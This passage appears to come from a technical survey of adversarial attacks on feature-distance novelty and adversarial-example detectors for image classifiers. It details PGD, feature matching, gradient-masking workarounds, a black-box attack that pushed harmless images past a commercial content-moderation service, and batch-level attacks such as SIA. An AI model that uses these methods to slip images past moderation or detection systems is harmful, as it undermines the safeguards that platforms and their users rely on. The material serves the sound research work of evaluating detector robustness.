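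The gradient comes from the chain rule. For ½‖h(x) − μ_k‖² it is J(x)ᵀ(h(x) − μ_k), where the matrix J(x) holds the response of each feature to each colour value. Take the mailbox in the three-class example, with features (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and suppose that brightening one particular colour value changes the features at a rate of (0.05, 0, −0.02). The difference h − μ_1 is (−0.7, 0.1, 0.4), so the derivative is

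0.05 · (−0.7) + 0 · 0.1 + (−0.02) · 0.4 = −0.043.

It is negative, so brightening this value brings the features closer to μ_1. The attack therefore brightens it and does the same calculation for all the other values at once.

The same method works for more complicated detectors. The Mahalanobis detector that Chen and colleagues attacked combines the distances from several layers into one probability p that the image is familiar. For an unfamiliar image, their attack raises −log(1 − p), so every layer the detector uses contributes to the gradient. The detector normally shifts the image slightly before scoring it, but the attack omits this step and so follows the gradient of a simplified detector.

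### Feature matching

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced feature matching in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, four years before Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse. They looked for a small change to a source image that would give it the features of an unrelated guide image, so their target was the feature vector of a single image instead of a class mean. They used a different optimiser from PGD, but with the same kind of limit on each colour value.

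The main test network was Caffenet, an early classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with 4,096 features in its second-to-last layer. A budget of 5/255 reduced the distance between source and guide features to 32% of its original value on average, and 10/255 reduced it to 12%. In a test with 100 random pairs at 10/255, the classifier gave the perturbed image the guide's class in 95 cases and never the source's. In 71% of the pairs in a similar test, the perturbed image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training features, which is a problem for a detector based on nearest-neighbour distance.

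Training seems to contribute little to the problem. When Sabour and colleagues replaced Caffenet's weights with random orthogonal ones, the attack at 10/255 still reduced the distance to 12%. On low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters, however, the method often failed unless the budget was so large that traces of the guide became visible. It worked on only some CIFAR-10 images, so the ImageNet results may not carry over to the 32 × 32 images used in most detector tests. It is also easier for an attacker to reach the edge of a cluster than to copy a particular image.

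Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used class means as targets in an attack on Openmax, a replacement for the softmax layer that compares an image with the mean of each class and can label it "unknown". Openmax works on the vector of class scores, one layer after h, so they matched those scores. Their starting images included two abstract patterns and two images of random noise, all of which Openmax had correctly labelled unknown. They tried to move each one into each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

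Aiming at the class means succeeded for 95% to 98% of the classes, depending on the image. Rozsa and colleagues also aimed at an artificial vector with a score of 100 for the desired class and −100 for the rest. This vector represents extreme confidence but lies far from any real cluster, and aiming at it succeeded for only 73% to 82% of the classes. The experiment used four unfamiliar images and set no fixed budget. Each attack stopped as soon as Openmax gave the desired answer, and the altered images remained close to the originals by a measure of visual similarity.

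### Why small changes are enough

For a small enough change, the score behaves almost like a linear function of the pixels. If g_i is the derivative of the score with respect to colour value i, then

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n.

Each δ_i can be at most ε in size, and the sum is largest when every δ_i equals ε with the same sign as g_i. The largest shift, to first order, is therefore

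ε · (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|).

A 32 × 32 colour image has n = 3,072 values. With ε = 1/255 and an average |g_i| of 0.05, the score can shift by 3,072 × 0.05/255, or about 0.6. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but it is close to the value for the mailbox image. Dividing that image's derivative of −0.043 by its current distance of 0.81 gives the derivative of the distance, about −0.053. The image's features have to move 0.71 closer to μ_1 to come within 0.1 of it. If the other colour values have effects of similar size, a budget of 1.2/255 would be enough.

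Random noise of the same size does far less, because most of its contributions cancel out. If each value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift is 0.05 · √3,072/255, or about 0.01, 55 times smaller. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that random noise of up to 16/255 had very little effect on the networks they tested, while deliberate perturbations of 8/255 did severe damage.

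*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small perturbations change the detection scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. Its detector searches for the perturbation that lowers an image's score the most, then uses the lowered score, which tends to drop further for unfamiliar images. But to first order, reversing a perturbation raises the score by as much as the original lowered it. An outlier attack, which tries to raise an unfamiliar image's score, should therefore be easy wherever that score is easy to lower.

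The linear estimate is less reliable for larger budgets because the derivatives change as the image changes. Sabour and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source image and solving the matching problem for that approximation. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, whereas the full attack on the same layer, which recomputes the gradient at every step, reduced the distance to 32% or less.

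### A lower limit on the perturbation

A bound in the other direction would help the defender. Suppose the network never stretches distances by more than a factor L, so that for any two images

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

This L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the features of x lie at distance d from the edge of the nearest cluster, the attacker has to move them at least that far, so

‖δ‖ ≥ d/L.

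The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If no value changes by more than ε, ‖δ‖ is at most ε√n, so no attack can succeed with ε below d/(L√n). For the mailbox, d = 0.71 and √n = 55.4. If L were 2.8, this bound would be about 1.2/255, in line with the first-order estimate.

For ordinary networks, nobody can show that L is anywhere near that small. The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. If each of 18 layers stretches distances by at most 2, the product is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, and the guarantee is only that the length of δ must exceed 0.0000027. Changing a single colour value by one brightness level gives a length of 0.0039, more than a thousand times as much. The true L is probably much smaller than the product, since the layers are unlikely to reach their maximum stretching in the same direction. But even the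 true L describes the place in the space of images where the features change fastest, and they may change much more slowly near the mailbox image.

Tracking the perturbation budget layer by layer also gives useless bounds for ordinary networks. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) could guarantee only an AUROC of zero for such networks in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*.

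Only the ratio d/L matters. Halving every feature would halve both d and L and leave the attacker's task unchanged. Tighter clusters increase d a little, but they offer no protection if the network stretches distances more in the gaps between clusters, where Su and colleagues saw perturbed images jump from one cluster to another.

### Unfamiliar images as starting points

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) perturbs unfamiliar images to make the classifier assign them to a chosen class, whereas most early research on adversarial perturbations started from familiar images. The detectors it tests reject images with low softmax confidence, so a perturbation that produces high confidence in the chosen class also tends to get past the detector, without attacking the detection score directly.

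One of those detectors was ODIN, which flattens the softmax probabilities and adjusts each image slightly before measuring confidence. The table shows how often the attack got past ODIN on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and how often it reached the chosen class on a different CIFAR-10 network that was adversarially trained on familiar images. The chosen class was either random or the one the network considered least likely for the unaltered image.

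| Starting images | ODIN evaded, 8/255 | ODIN evaded, 16/255 | Random class reached, 8/255 | Least likely class reached, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | – | – | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 72.6% | 99.8% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
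| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 87.9% | 7.1% |

On the adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded about twice as often when it started from unfamiliar photographs as from familiar ones, and almost four times as often when it started from random noise. The training had made the network's output less sensitive to small changes in CIFAR-10 images, but it only partly protected other images. The target class mattered even more. Starting from noise, the attack reached a random class in 87.9% of cases but the least likely class in only 7.1%, so an attacker who can choose the class has a large advantage.

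A type of starting image that works against one network may fail against another. Images that started as noise almost never evaded ODIN on the network in the table, but they nearly always did on a second network.

Sehwag and colleagues also printed altered signs and logos and showed them to a traffic-sign classifier. They randomly varied lighting, angle and size during the search so that the changes would still work when seen through a camera. The classifier classified their custom signs as the intended traffic sign in 95.2% of cases. The changes could be of any size within a marked area of the sign, so the result doesn't show that a small change to a mailbox would still work after printing.

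### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

If the gradients are uninformative, an attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a detector look more robust than it is.

Sehwag and colleagues suspected that their search was missing successful perturbations against a detector whose network had learned to spread its probabilities evenly across classes when shown synthetic unfamiliar images. With perturbations limited to 16/255, at most 47.5% of their attacks got past this detector, compared with up to 99.8% for ODIN. When they removed the limit, the success rate still did not approach 100%. Without a limit, an attacker can replace the entire image with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of those, so the search was clearly failing to find perturbations that would have succeeded.

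One reason PGD can fail is that the score is flat around the input. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If every unit in some layer outputs zero, small pixel changes don't affect the score and the gradient is exactly zero. PGD can still use a tiny gradient because it needs only the sign, but a gradient of exactly zero gives it no direction to move in. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this is more of a problem for outlier attacks. A classifier that works well is unlikely to be flat everywhere within the budget around a familiar image, but it may well be flat around an unfamiliar one.

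On MNIST, they attacked the softmax confidence of classifiers trained to keep it low on unfamiliar images, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their standard attack was already strong, with 500 steps and five random starts. But a random change as large as 0.3 often moved the image straight into a flat region, where the attack got stuck.

Their first repair was to start within 0.01 of the original image. That wasn't enough, because many of the original images were in flat regions too. They then added a second attack that started by increasing the contrast as far as the budget allowed. It set pixels brighter than 0.7 to 1 and darkened all others by 0.3, stopping at zero. These high-contrast images more often had usable gradients. From there the attack took 200 steps, going back and halving the step size whenever a step failed to raise the confidence.

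Finally, Bitterwolf and colleagues used the best images found against each model as starting points for attacking all the others, and recorded the worst result for every image. One training method they compared looked much more robust without these transferred images, although a nearly identical method did not. They warn that their measurements may still overestimate the robustness of some models.

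Geometric scores cause two more problems for the attack. The nearest-mean and Mahalanobis scores use only the closest class, so the gradient always points towards that class, even if a more distant one would be easier to reach by changing the pixels. Near the midpoint between two class means, the closest class may also switch back and forth from step to step. Running the attack separately for each class avoids both problems.

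A nearest-neighbour score depends on a search through the training features, and the k-th neighbour can change abruptly as h moves. The attacker can hold the neighbours fixed for one step and then search again, or skip the search and match the features of one accepted image, as Sabour and colleagues did.

Some detectors add random noise to the image or transform it at random before scoring it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws. For processing steps with no useful gradient, Sehwag and colleagues searched using a smooth approximation, then tested the result on the real system.

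Attacks that use no gradients from the target provide another check. They have less information than white-box PGD, so if they do more damage, the gradients were probably misleading. *HALO* (2025), which trains a detector to resist both inlier and outlier attacks, includes two such tests. One exchanges adversarial images with another robust detector, ATD, and the other adapts Square Attack, a search method. *HALO* also varies the number of PGD steps, and the attack doesn't get much stronger after about 40. This plateau rules out the possibility that the attack was too short, but an attack stuck in a flat region also stops improving, so the gradient-free tests are still needed.

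### Attacks with less knowledge

An attacker who has no access to the model can use the same gradient-free methods. Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which returned only its confidence in five categories. They estimated the gradient by changing random groups of pixels and measuring how the confidences changed. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, and were able to move every one from "safe" into each of the other four categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs". This took 3,000 queries on average. Limiting or monitoring queries would make such an attack harder.

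An attacker can also build the perturbation on one network and use it against another. Sabour and colleagues found that 54% of their perturbed images also fooled other networks, but those networks usually did not assign the images to the guide's class. Transfer has become more practical now that many applications use the same few public networks. Inkawhich and colleagues studied this situation in 2023 with CLIP, a family of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a short description of each class. CLIP then compares an image with every description, and a detector rejects the image if none match well.

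Their inlier attack requires neither the class list nor any training data. It simply pushes the features away from where they started:

minimise the cosine of the angle between h(x + δ) and h(x), with ε = 16/255.

When pet photographs were perturbed using one CLIP network, the detector on that network rejected 98.7% of them. On the other CLIP networks, it rejected 89.8% on average, and 96.2% when the perturbations were built on two networks at once. A task with 100 ImageNet classes was harder, with rejection rates of 85.3% on the same network, 54.5% on the others, and 66.6% with two source networks.

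The two-network perturbations also transferred to DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. With a linear classifier on DINOv2's features, the detector rejected 79.2% of the perturbed pet photographs. It rejected 47.8% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, even though the attack had never used a nearest-neighbour search.

The outlier attack needs the name of one class. The attacker writes a description of that class, computes the description's feature vector, and uses that vector as the target, much as Rozsa and colleagues used a class mean. A second term pushes the image away from its starting point, which helps the attack transfer to other networks. The detector on the source network accepted every image that the attack produced from random noise, generally with higher scores than real photographs. On a CLIP network that the attack had not used, the detector accepted 69.4% of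 the images in the pet task and 82.6% in a task with 20 ImageNet classes.

Inkawhich and colleagues give no limit on pixel changes for this direction, and they left attacks that start from natural images to later work. A noise image, unlike a perturbed photograph of a mailbox, doesn't have to stay recognisable. The experiment therefore shows that an outlier attack can succeed with very little knowledge, but not that a small change to an ordinary photograph is enough.

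## How earlier feature-distance detectors were broken

Much of what researchers know about attacking feature-space detectors comes from a related problem, detecting attacks on a classifier. These attacks start with an image from a known class. For example, a stop sign might be perturbed so that the classifier reads it as a speed limit sign. The detector should flag the image because its features are unusual for a speed limit sign, which is much the same reasoning as in novelty detection.

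### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed one of the first detectors of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They measured how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer. If the classifier predicts class t, which has n training images x_1, …, x_n, the score is

density(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / σ² ).

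The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the density shrinks with distance. The detector rejects x if the density falls below a threshold. Combining the density with a measure of the network's uncertainty gave an AUROC of 90% or more in some cases.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector and nine others. Their attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that works by minimising

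‖δ‖² + c · max( (highest score of any other class) − (score of the target class), −κ ).

The constant c balances the two goals, and κ sets how confident the wrong prediction has to be. With κ = 0, the target class scores only slightly higher than the next-highest class.

They first ran this attack without accounting for the detector. Kernel density detected the perturbed MNIST digits but not the perturbed CIFAR-10 images. 80% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images had a higher density than the originals, so rejecting low-density images could not work on that dataset.

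For MNIST they added a term to the quantity inside the brackets of c, so that the attack also paid a penalty for low density:

max( −log density(x + δ) − m, 0 ),

where m is the median of −log density over the training images. The penalty disappears once the perturbed digit has a higher density than half of the training images. Carlini and Wagner ran the ordinary attack first and used its result as the starting point for the extended one.

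The new attack got past the detector, but the average length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81. Spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, this raises the typical change per pixel from 7% to 14% of the pixel range, at which point people begin to notice the change. The attacker did not need the defender's training images, because a density estimate built from a separate 5% of the data worked equally well.

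The detector made attacks on MNIST harder. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers had already shown some resistance on MNIST. They also warn against judging a detector on MNIST alone, because most of the defences that helped there helped much less on CIFAR-10.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues looked at how an image's neighbours are spaced, in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). Let r_1, …, r_k be the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, in order and measured in one layer of the network. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is estimated as

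LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σ log(r_i / r_k) ).

An image whose three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4. If the distances are 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the LID is 16. An image that sits apart from the data tends to have neighbours at similar distances, and so a high LID. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial images and trained a simple classifier on the LID values from all layers to detect them. When Lee and colleagues tested this detector on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC ranged from 82.2% to 99.7% over four standard attacks.

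Ma and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by adding the LID to the attack's objective, but the attack never succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced the failure to the search for neighbours. The attack followed the distances to the current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the features move, so the attack got stuck.

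Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector instead of repairing that search. They raised κ so that the attack produced confident wrong predictions. With a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the perturbed images, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The detector had learned to recognize adversarial images from examples made by other attacks, and these images looked different.

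*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) also varied the confidence of the attack, and found that LID was ineffective against adversarial images generated on a different network. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had never meant LID as a defence, but the results are still evidence against the idea that a high LID is a basic property of adversarial images.

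### Fixed class centres

Kernel density and LID detectors use whatever clusters a network already has. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) created the clusters deliberately, a year before Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse. They proposed a classifier meant to resist attacks rather than a separate detector, but many novelty detectors rely on the same geometry.

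They chose a centre μ_k for each class before training and never moved it. All centres had length 10, and the smallest angle between any two was as large as possible, which makes them a simplex ETF. The training loss for an image of class y was half its squared distance from the right centre:

L(x, y) = ½ ‖h(x) − μ_y‖².

The trained network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre, which is the neural-collapse property NC4. The centres satisfy NC2 from the start, and the loss pushes the features towards NC1.

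Pang and colleagues started from a theoretical result that a robust classifier can need far more training data than an ordinary one. They hoped that dense clusters would make better use of the existing data, because each feature vector would have many neighbours of its own class. Features with loss L lie at distance √(2L) from the centre, so reducing the loss packs them into a smaller ball. In 100 dimensions, halving the loss divides the ball's volume by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

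Pang and colleagues argued that the ordinary softmax loss spreads features out because it depends only on differences between class scores. Papyan and colleagues later found that ordinary training also produces tight clusters if it continues long enough. Pang and colleagues also suggested using their new loss to measure a prediction's uncertainty, which amounts to the nearest-mean detection score.

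The first results were encouraging. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, without attack and under untargeted PGD.

| Training | No attack | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 50 steps | 16/255, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax loss | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Fixed centres in random directions | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| Fixed centres in a simplex ETF | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% | 17.5% |

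Tight clusters seemed to help even with random centres, and spacing the centres evenly seemed to help further. Pang and colleagues had also adapted the attacks to their defence, with PGD either increasing the distance from the correct centre or reducing the distance to a chosen wrong one. They tried several random starts, and increasing the number of steps from 50 to 200 made little difference. A gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

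Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the defence came without an adaptive analysis. They overlook these experiments, but the defence was much weaker than the experiments had suggested.

The first clue was in the class scores, which the network computes from the distances to the centres. The highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. The squared distance between two centres of length 10 is 2 · 10² · (1 + 1/9), or about 222, so an image at its own centre is that far from every other centre in squared distance. The softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack on the softmax loss then has no gradient to follow, so compact, widely spaced clusters can cause gradient masking on their own.

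Dividing the scores by a large constant reduced the accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. This was suspicious, since rescaling changes none of the predictions. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and aimed directly at the centre of each class k in turn:

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − μ_k‖² within the budget.

Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The attack was the simplest form of feature matching, using targets that the defender had fixed in advance.

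Apart from a factor of one half, this is the same loss that Pang and colleagues used in their targeted attack. One difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every class as a target, which gives the attack several chances per image. A separate weakness of the untargeted attack in the table is that it only pushes the features away from the correct centre. In the three-class example, moving the features from (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) increases the loss, but μ_1 is still the nearest centre, so the prediction doesn't change. Neither paper tests which of these differences mattered.

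Tramèr and colleagues report the accuracy but not the final distances, so we can't tell how many of their images would have passed a detector with a strict distance limit. An image changes class as soon as it passes the midpoint between two centres, where it is still about 7.5 from either one. But the attack keeps pulling the features towards the target centre after the prediction changes.

They also report no attack on networks that combined fixed centres with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues had measured accuracies of 53.5% and 55.0% for two such networks at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 47.8% and 53.9% for adversarial training with the softmax loss.

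### Copying the class scores of a clean image

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, based their detector on the class scores, one layer after h. Let g_i(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class i. The detector adds random noise η to the image many times and measures how much this lead shrinks on average:

D_i(x) = g_i(x) − E[ g_i(x + η) ].

The detector rejects the image if D_i is too large for any class i. It assumes that noise should barely affect the prediction for a real image but easily disturb the prediction for an adversarial one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the claimed detection rate was 71.4%.

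Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the usual attacks produce a large D_i for different reasons. Suppose noise reduces a clean image's lead from 8 to 7, so D_i is 1. PGD pushes the wrong class as far ahead as it can, so its lead might be 30. If noise then reduces that lead to 15, D_i is 15. An attack that minimizes the perturbation stops when the lead is barely positive, say 0.1. Noise might then reduce it to −6, making D_i 6.1. To evade the detector, the attacker needs an image with an ordinary lead that changes little under noise.

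Clean images already have such leads, so Tramèr and colleagues copied one. They took a clean image x_t of another class and, writing z for the vector of class scores, minimised

‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖².

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught only 17% of the images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When the attack also averaged its objective over random noise, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some clean images by mistake. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise in their own tests, but they used the usual PGD objective, which still produced overconfident predictions. Hosseini and colleagues independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

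Attacks could also copy a clean image's features, one step earlier in the network than its class scores. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a complicated CIFAR-10 classifier that took the features of an ordinary network as input and came with a detector for unusual class probabilities. They matched those features to the features of a clean image from another class, which fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. They expected matching class scores to work less well against an adversarially trained classifier, because its scores are harder to match.

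### Watching several layers

Checking more than one layer does not necessarily help. Carlini and Wagner tested an early detector that ran a series of checks on successive layers and rejected an image if it failed any of them. On CIFAR-10, the first check caught 56% of the adversarial images but also rejected 40% of the clean ones. The whole series rejected 98% of the clean images.

Lee and colleagues had more success by computing a Mahalanobis score in each layer and learning how to weight the scores. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, their detector's AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for LID and 55.9% for kernel density combined with softmax confidence.

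In another test, the detectors were trained only on a one-step attack and then tested on an iterated version of it. The kernel density detector had an AUROC of 16.2%, meaning it usually ranked adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 98.9%. But none of these attacks were designed to evade the detector, and attacks on the Mahalanobis score itself, such as Fort's on unfamiliar images, are much more effective.

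### Judging whole batches

A defender can also examine many images together. Each perturbed image may look normal by itself while the group is too uniform, or too spread out, to be a sample of real images. The usual test compares two sets A and B by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B).

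The defender compares the incoming batch with a set of clean images. The comparison uses the similarity of pairs of images, exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / 2σ²), where f(x) is the output of some layer. If both sets come from the same distribution, the difference between them should be close to zero, so the defender raises an alarm if it is too large to be chance.

An early version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test failed when Carlini and Wagner gave it 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Later versions that compare features did far better. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) found that one of them, SAMMD, detected every batch of 30 PGD images.

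Kaya and colleagues then designed the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) to defeat both kinds of reply, several layers and whole batches. It perturbs 250 images together and minimises

γ · Σ over layers i of MMD_i(clean images, perturbed images) + Σ over images j of (softmax loss of image j on its target class).

The clean images are ones the classifier assigns to the target classes. The first sum makes the perturbed batch resemble these images in every layer, and the second makes each perturbed image reach its target class. The attack uses 200 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255.

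Experiments on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 showed that SIA needs to target every layer. When it targeted only the second-to-last layer, SAMMD, which uses that layer, detected only 1% of batches of 100, but tests on most of the earlier layers still detected 80% to 100%. When SIA targeted all layers, no layer's test detected more than 3%, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier.

The weight γ controls the trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading SAMMD. At γ = 1, every image fooled the classifier, but SAMMD detected 20% of batches of 300. At γ = 32, 97% of images fooled the classifier and SAMMD detected 6% of batches. At γ = 128, SAMMD detected almost no batches, but only 58% of images fooled the classifier.

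Feature matching failed to evade detection when Kaya and colleagues tried to match one clean image in all layers at once. The perturbed images reached their targets 99% of the time, but the test on at least one layer detected every batch. Two images that are close in one layer are often far apart in another, so it is hard to match a single clean image in every layer. SIA only has to match the distribution, so a perturbed image can resemble different clean images in different layers. For example, a candle that the attack turned into a bow tie was closest to an orange in one layer, to a lampshade in a later one, and to a bow tie near the end.

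SIA also weakened detectors that judge images one at a time, although Kaya and colleagues had not adapted it to those detectors. The table shows the share of clean images each detector must reject to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. A detector that guessed at random would have to reject 95% of clean images.

| Detector | What it examines | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Density in the second-to-last layer | 40% | 95% |
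| I-Defender | Gaussian clusters in the second-to-last layer | 34% | 92% |
| The Odds are Odd | Class scores under noise | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | Nearest neighbours in all layers | 83% | 90% |

Kaya and colleagues note an exception for defenders who have many adversarial images. With 2,000 of them, half for tuning and half for testing, SAMMD detected 78% of the SIA batches with a 4% false alarm rate, while the best single-layer test detected 27%. A defender would rarely have that many, and these tests also assume that each batch is either entirely adversarial or entirely clean.

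SIA was weaker in two other settings. On an adversarially trained network, only 42% of its images reached their targets at the same budget, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. When Kaya and colleagues built the images on one ResNet-50 and used them against another, 46% still fooled the classifier, but the test on the most sensitive layer detected 84% of batches of 100.

### What the detectors had been tested on

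The shared mistake was to judge a detector by attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attack designed only to cause a wrong prediction may leave the features in a sparse region or make the prediction unusually confident. These traces are easy to detect, but an attacker can cause a wrong prediction without leaving them. Borji's 2026 experiment with large perturbations shows the same problem.

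Some defenders, including Ma and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues, tested their methods against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. But their attacks were too weak to find the perturbations that later attacks found. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, yet they broke all thirteen defences they examined. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless there is good reason to think the search for perturbations was effective.

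Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. SIA is meant as a general-purpose attack, and it brings most detectors close to chance. But the noise test of Roth and colleagues kept some ability to detect under SIA, while the attack designed for that test reduced detection to zero, so a detector that withstands SIA may still fail against an attack designed for that detector.

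These results apply only partly to novelty detection. The attacks on kernel density, LID, fixed centres and class scores all start from familiar images, whose features usually lie in or near the cluster of their own class. The attacker has to move them into another cluster and overturn a correct prediction. An outlier attack has no correct prediction to overturn, but the features of an unfamiliar image usually start outside the clusters and may have to move further. A detector that misses perturbed familiar images may also still be good at rejecting unperturbed unfamiliar ones.

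Kaya and colleagues ran one experiment on novelty detection, using ReAct, which caps unusually large values in the second-to-last layer before computing a detection score from the class scores. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar data, ReAct's FPR95 was 19%. They then perturbed the house numbers with SIA, using CIFAR-10 images as the clean set and a budget of only 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The FPR95 rose to 95%, which is no better than guessing.

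## Whether tightly collapsed clusters help the defender or the attacker

Pang and colleagues designed their fixed-centre classifier to have tight, evenly spaced clusters, but an attack still broke it. One broken defence does not prove that collapse is useless against attacks, and several researchers have argued that it helps the defender.

### The case for the defender

Papyan and colleagues linked neural collapse to robustness in the paper that introduced it. Part of their argument is a theorem. Suppose a feature vector is its class mean plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, and a designer can put the C class means anywhere within distance 1 of the origin. They proved that, as the noise becomes very small, a simplex ETF gives the fewest classification errors. The error rate then falls roughly like

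exp(−β/σ²), with β = C/(4(C − 1)).

Two vertices of the simplex have a squared distance of 2C/(C − 1), and noise causes an error when it carries the feature past the midpoint between them. The squared distance to the midpoint is a quarter of that, C/(2(C − 1)). The Gaussian formula divides this by 2σ², so β is C/(4(C − 1)), or 0.28 for ten classes. Shrinking σ from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore reduces the exponential factor exp(−β/σ²) from about one in a thousand to about one in a trillion, so tight clusters greatly help the defender against random noise in the features.

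Papyan and colleagues also measured robustness during training. For each of their 21 combinations of dataset and network, they took 100 test images and used the DeepFool attack to search for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class. The perturbations got longer as training continued past zero error. The median increase was 2.5% of the length of the image vector and the mean increase was 24.5%, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest. This correlation over time doesn't show that collapse caused the increase, because longer training changes more than the geometry of the last layer. DeepFool also gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation, so part of the increase could be due to the search becoming harder.

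Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, make a related argument for networks trained with squared error. They compare the class means with the scatter inside the classes, using a signal-to-noise matrix:

SNR = Σ_W^(−1/2) · [μ_1 − μ_G, …, μ_C − μ_G].

The smallest nonzero singular value of this matrix measures how far apart the classes are in the direction where they are hardest to separate. In Han and colleagues' model of training, all the nonzero singular values grow without limit and become equal. They point out that raising the smallest one makes linear separation more resistant to random noise and to adversarial noise of limited length.

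A novelty detector should also benefit from the smaller margin for error that tight clusters leave an attacker.

All of these arguments concern the size of the disturbance in feature space, while an attacker's budget limits the change in pixels. In the three-class example, the means are 1.73 apart. If the scatter within classes falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the separation rises from 17 to 173 times the scatter, but moving features from one mean to another still takes a shift of 1.73. The model that Han and colleagues use can't determine how large a pixel change would produce that shift, because it treats the features as free variables and contains no images.

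The theory also describes an end state that many networks do not reach. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet.

### What an attack does to the simplex

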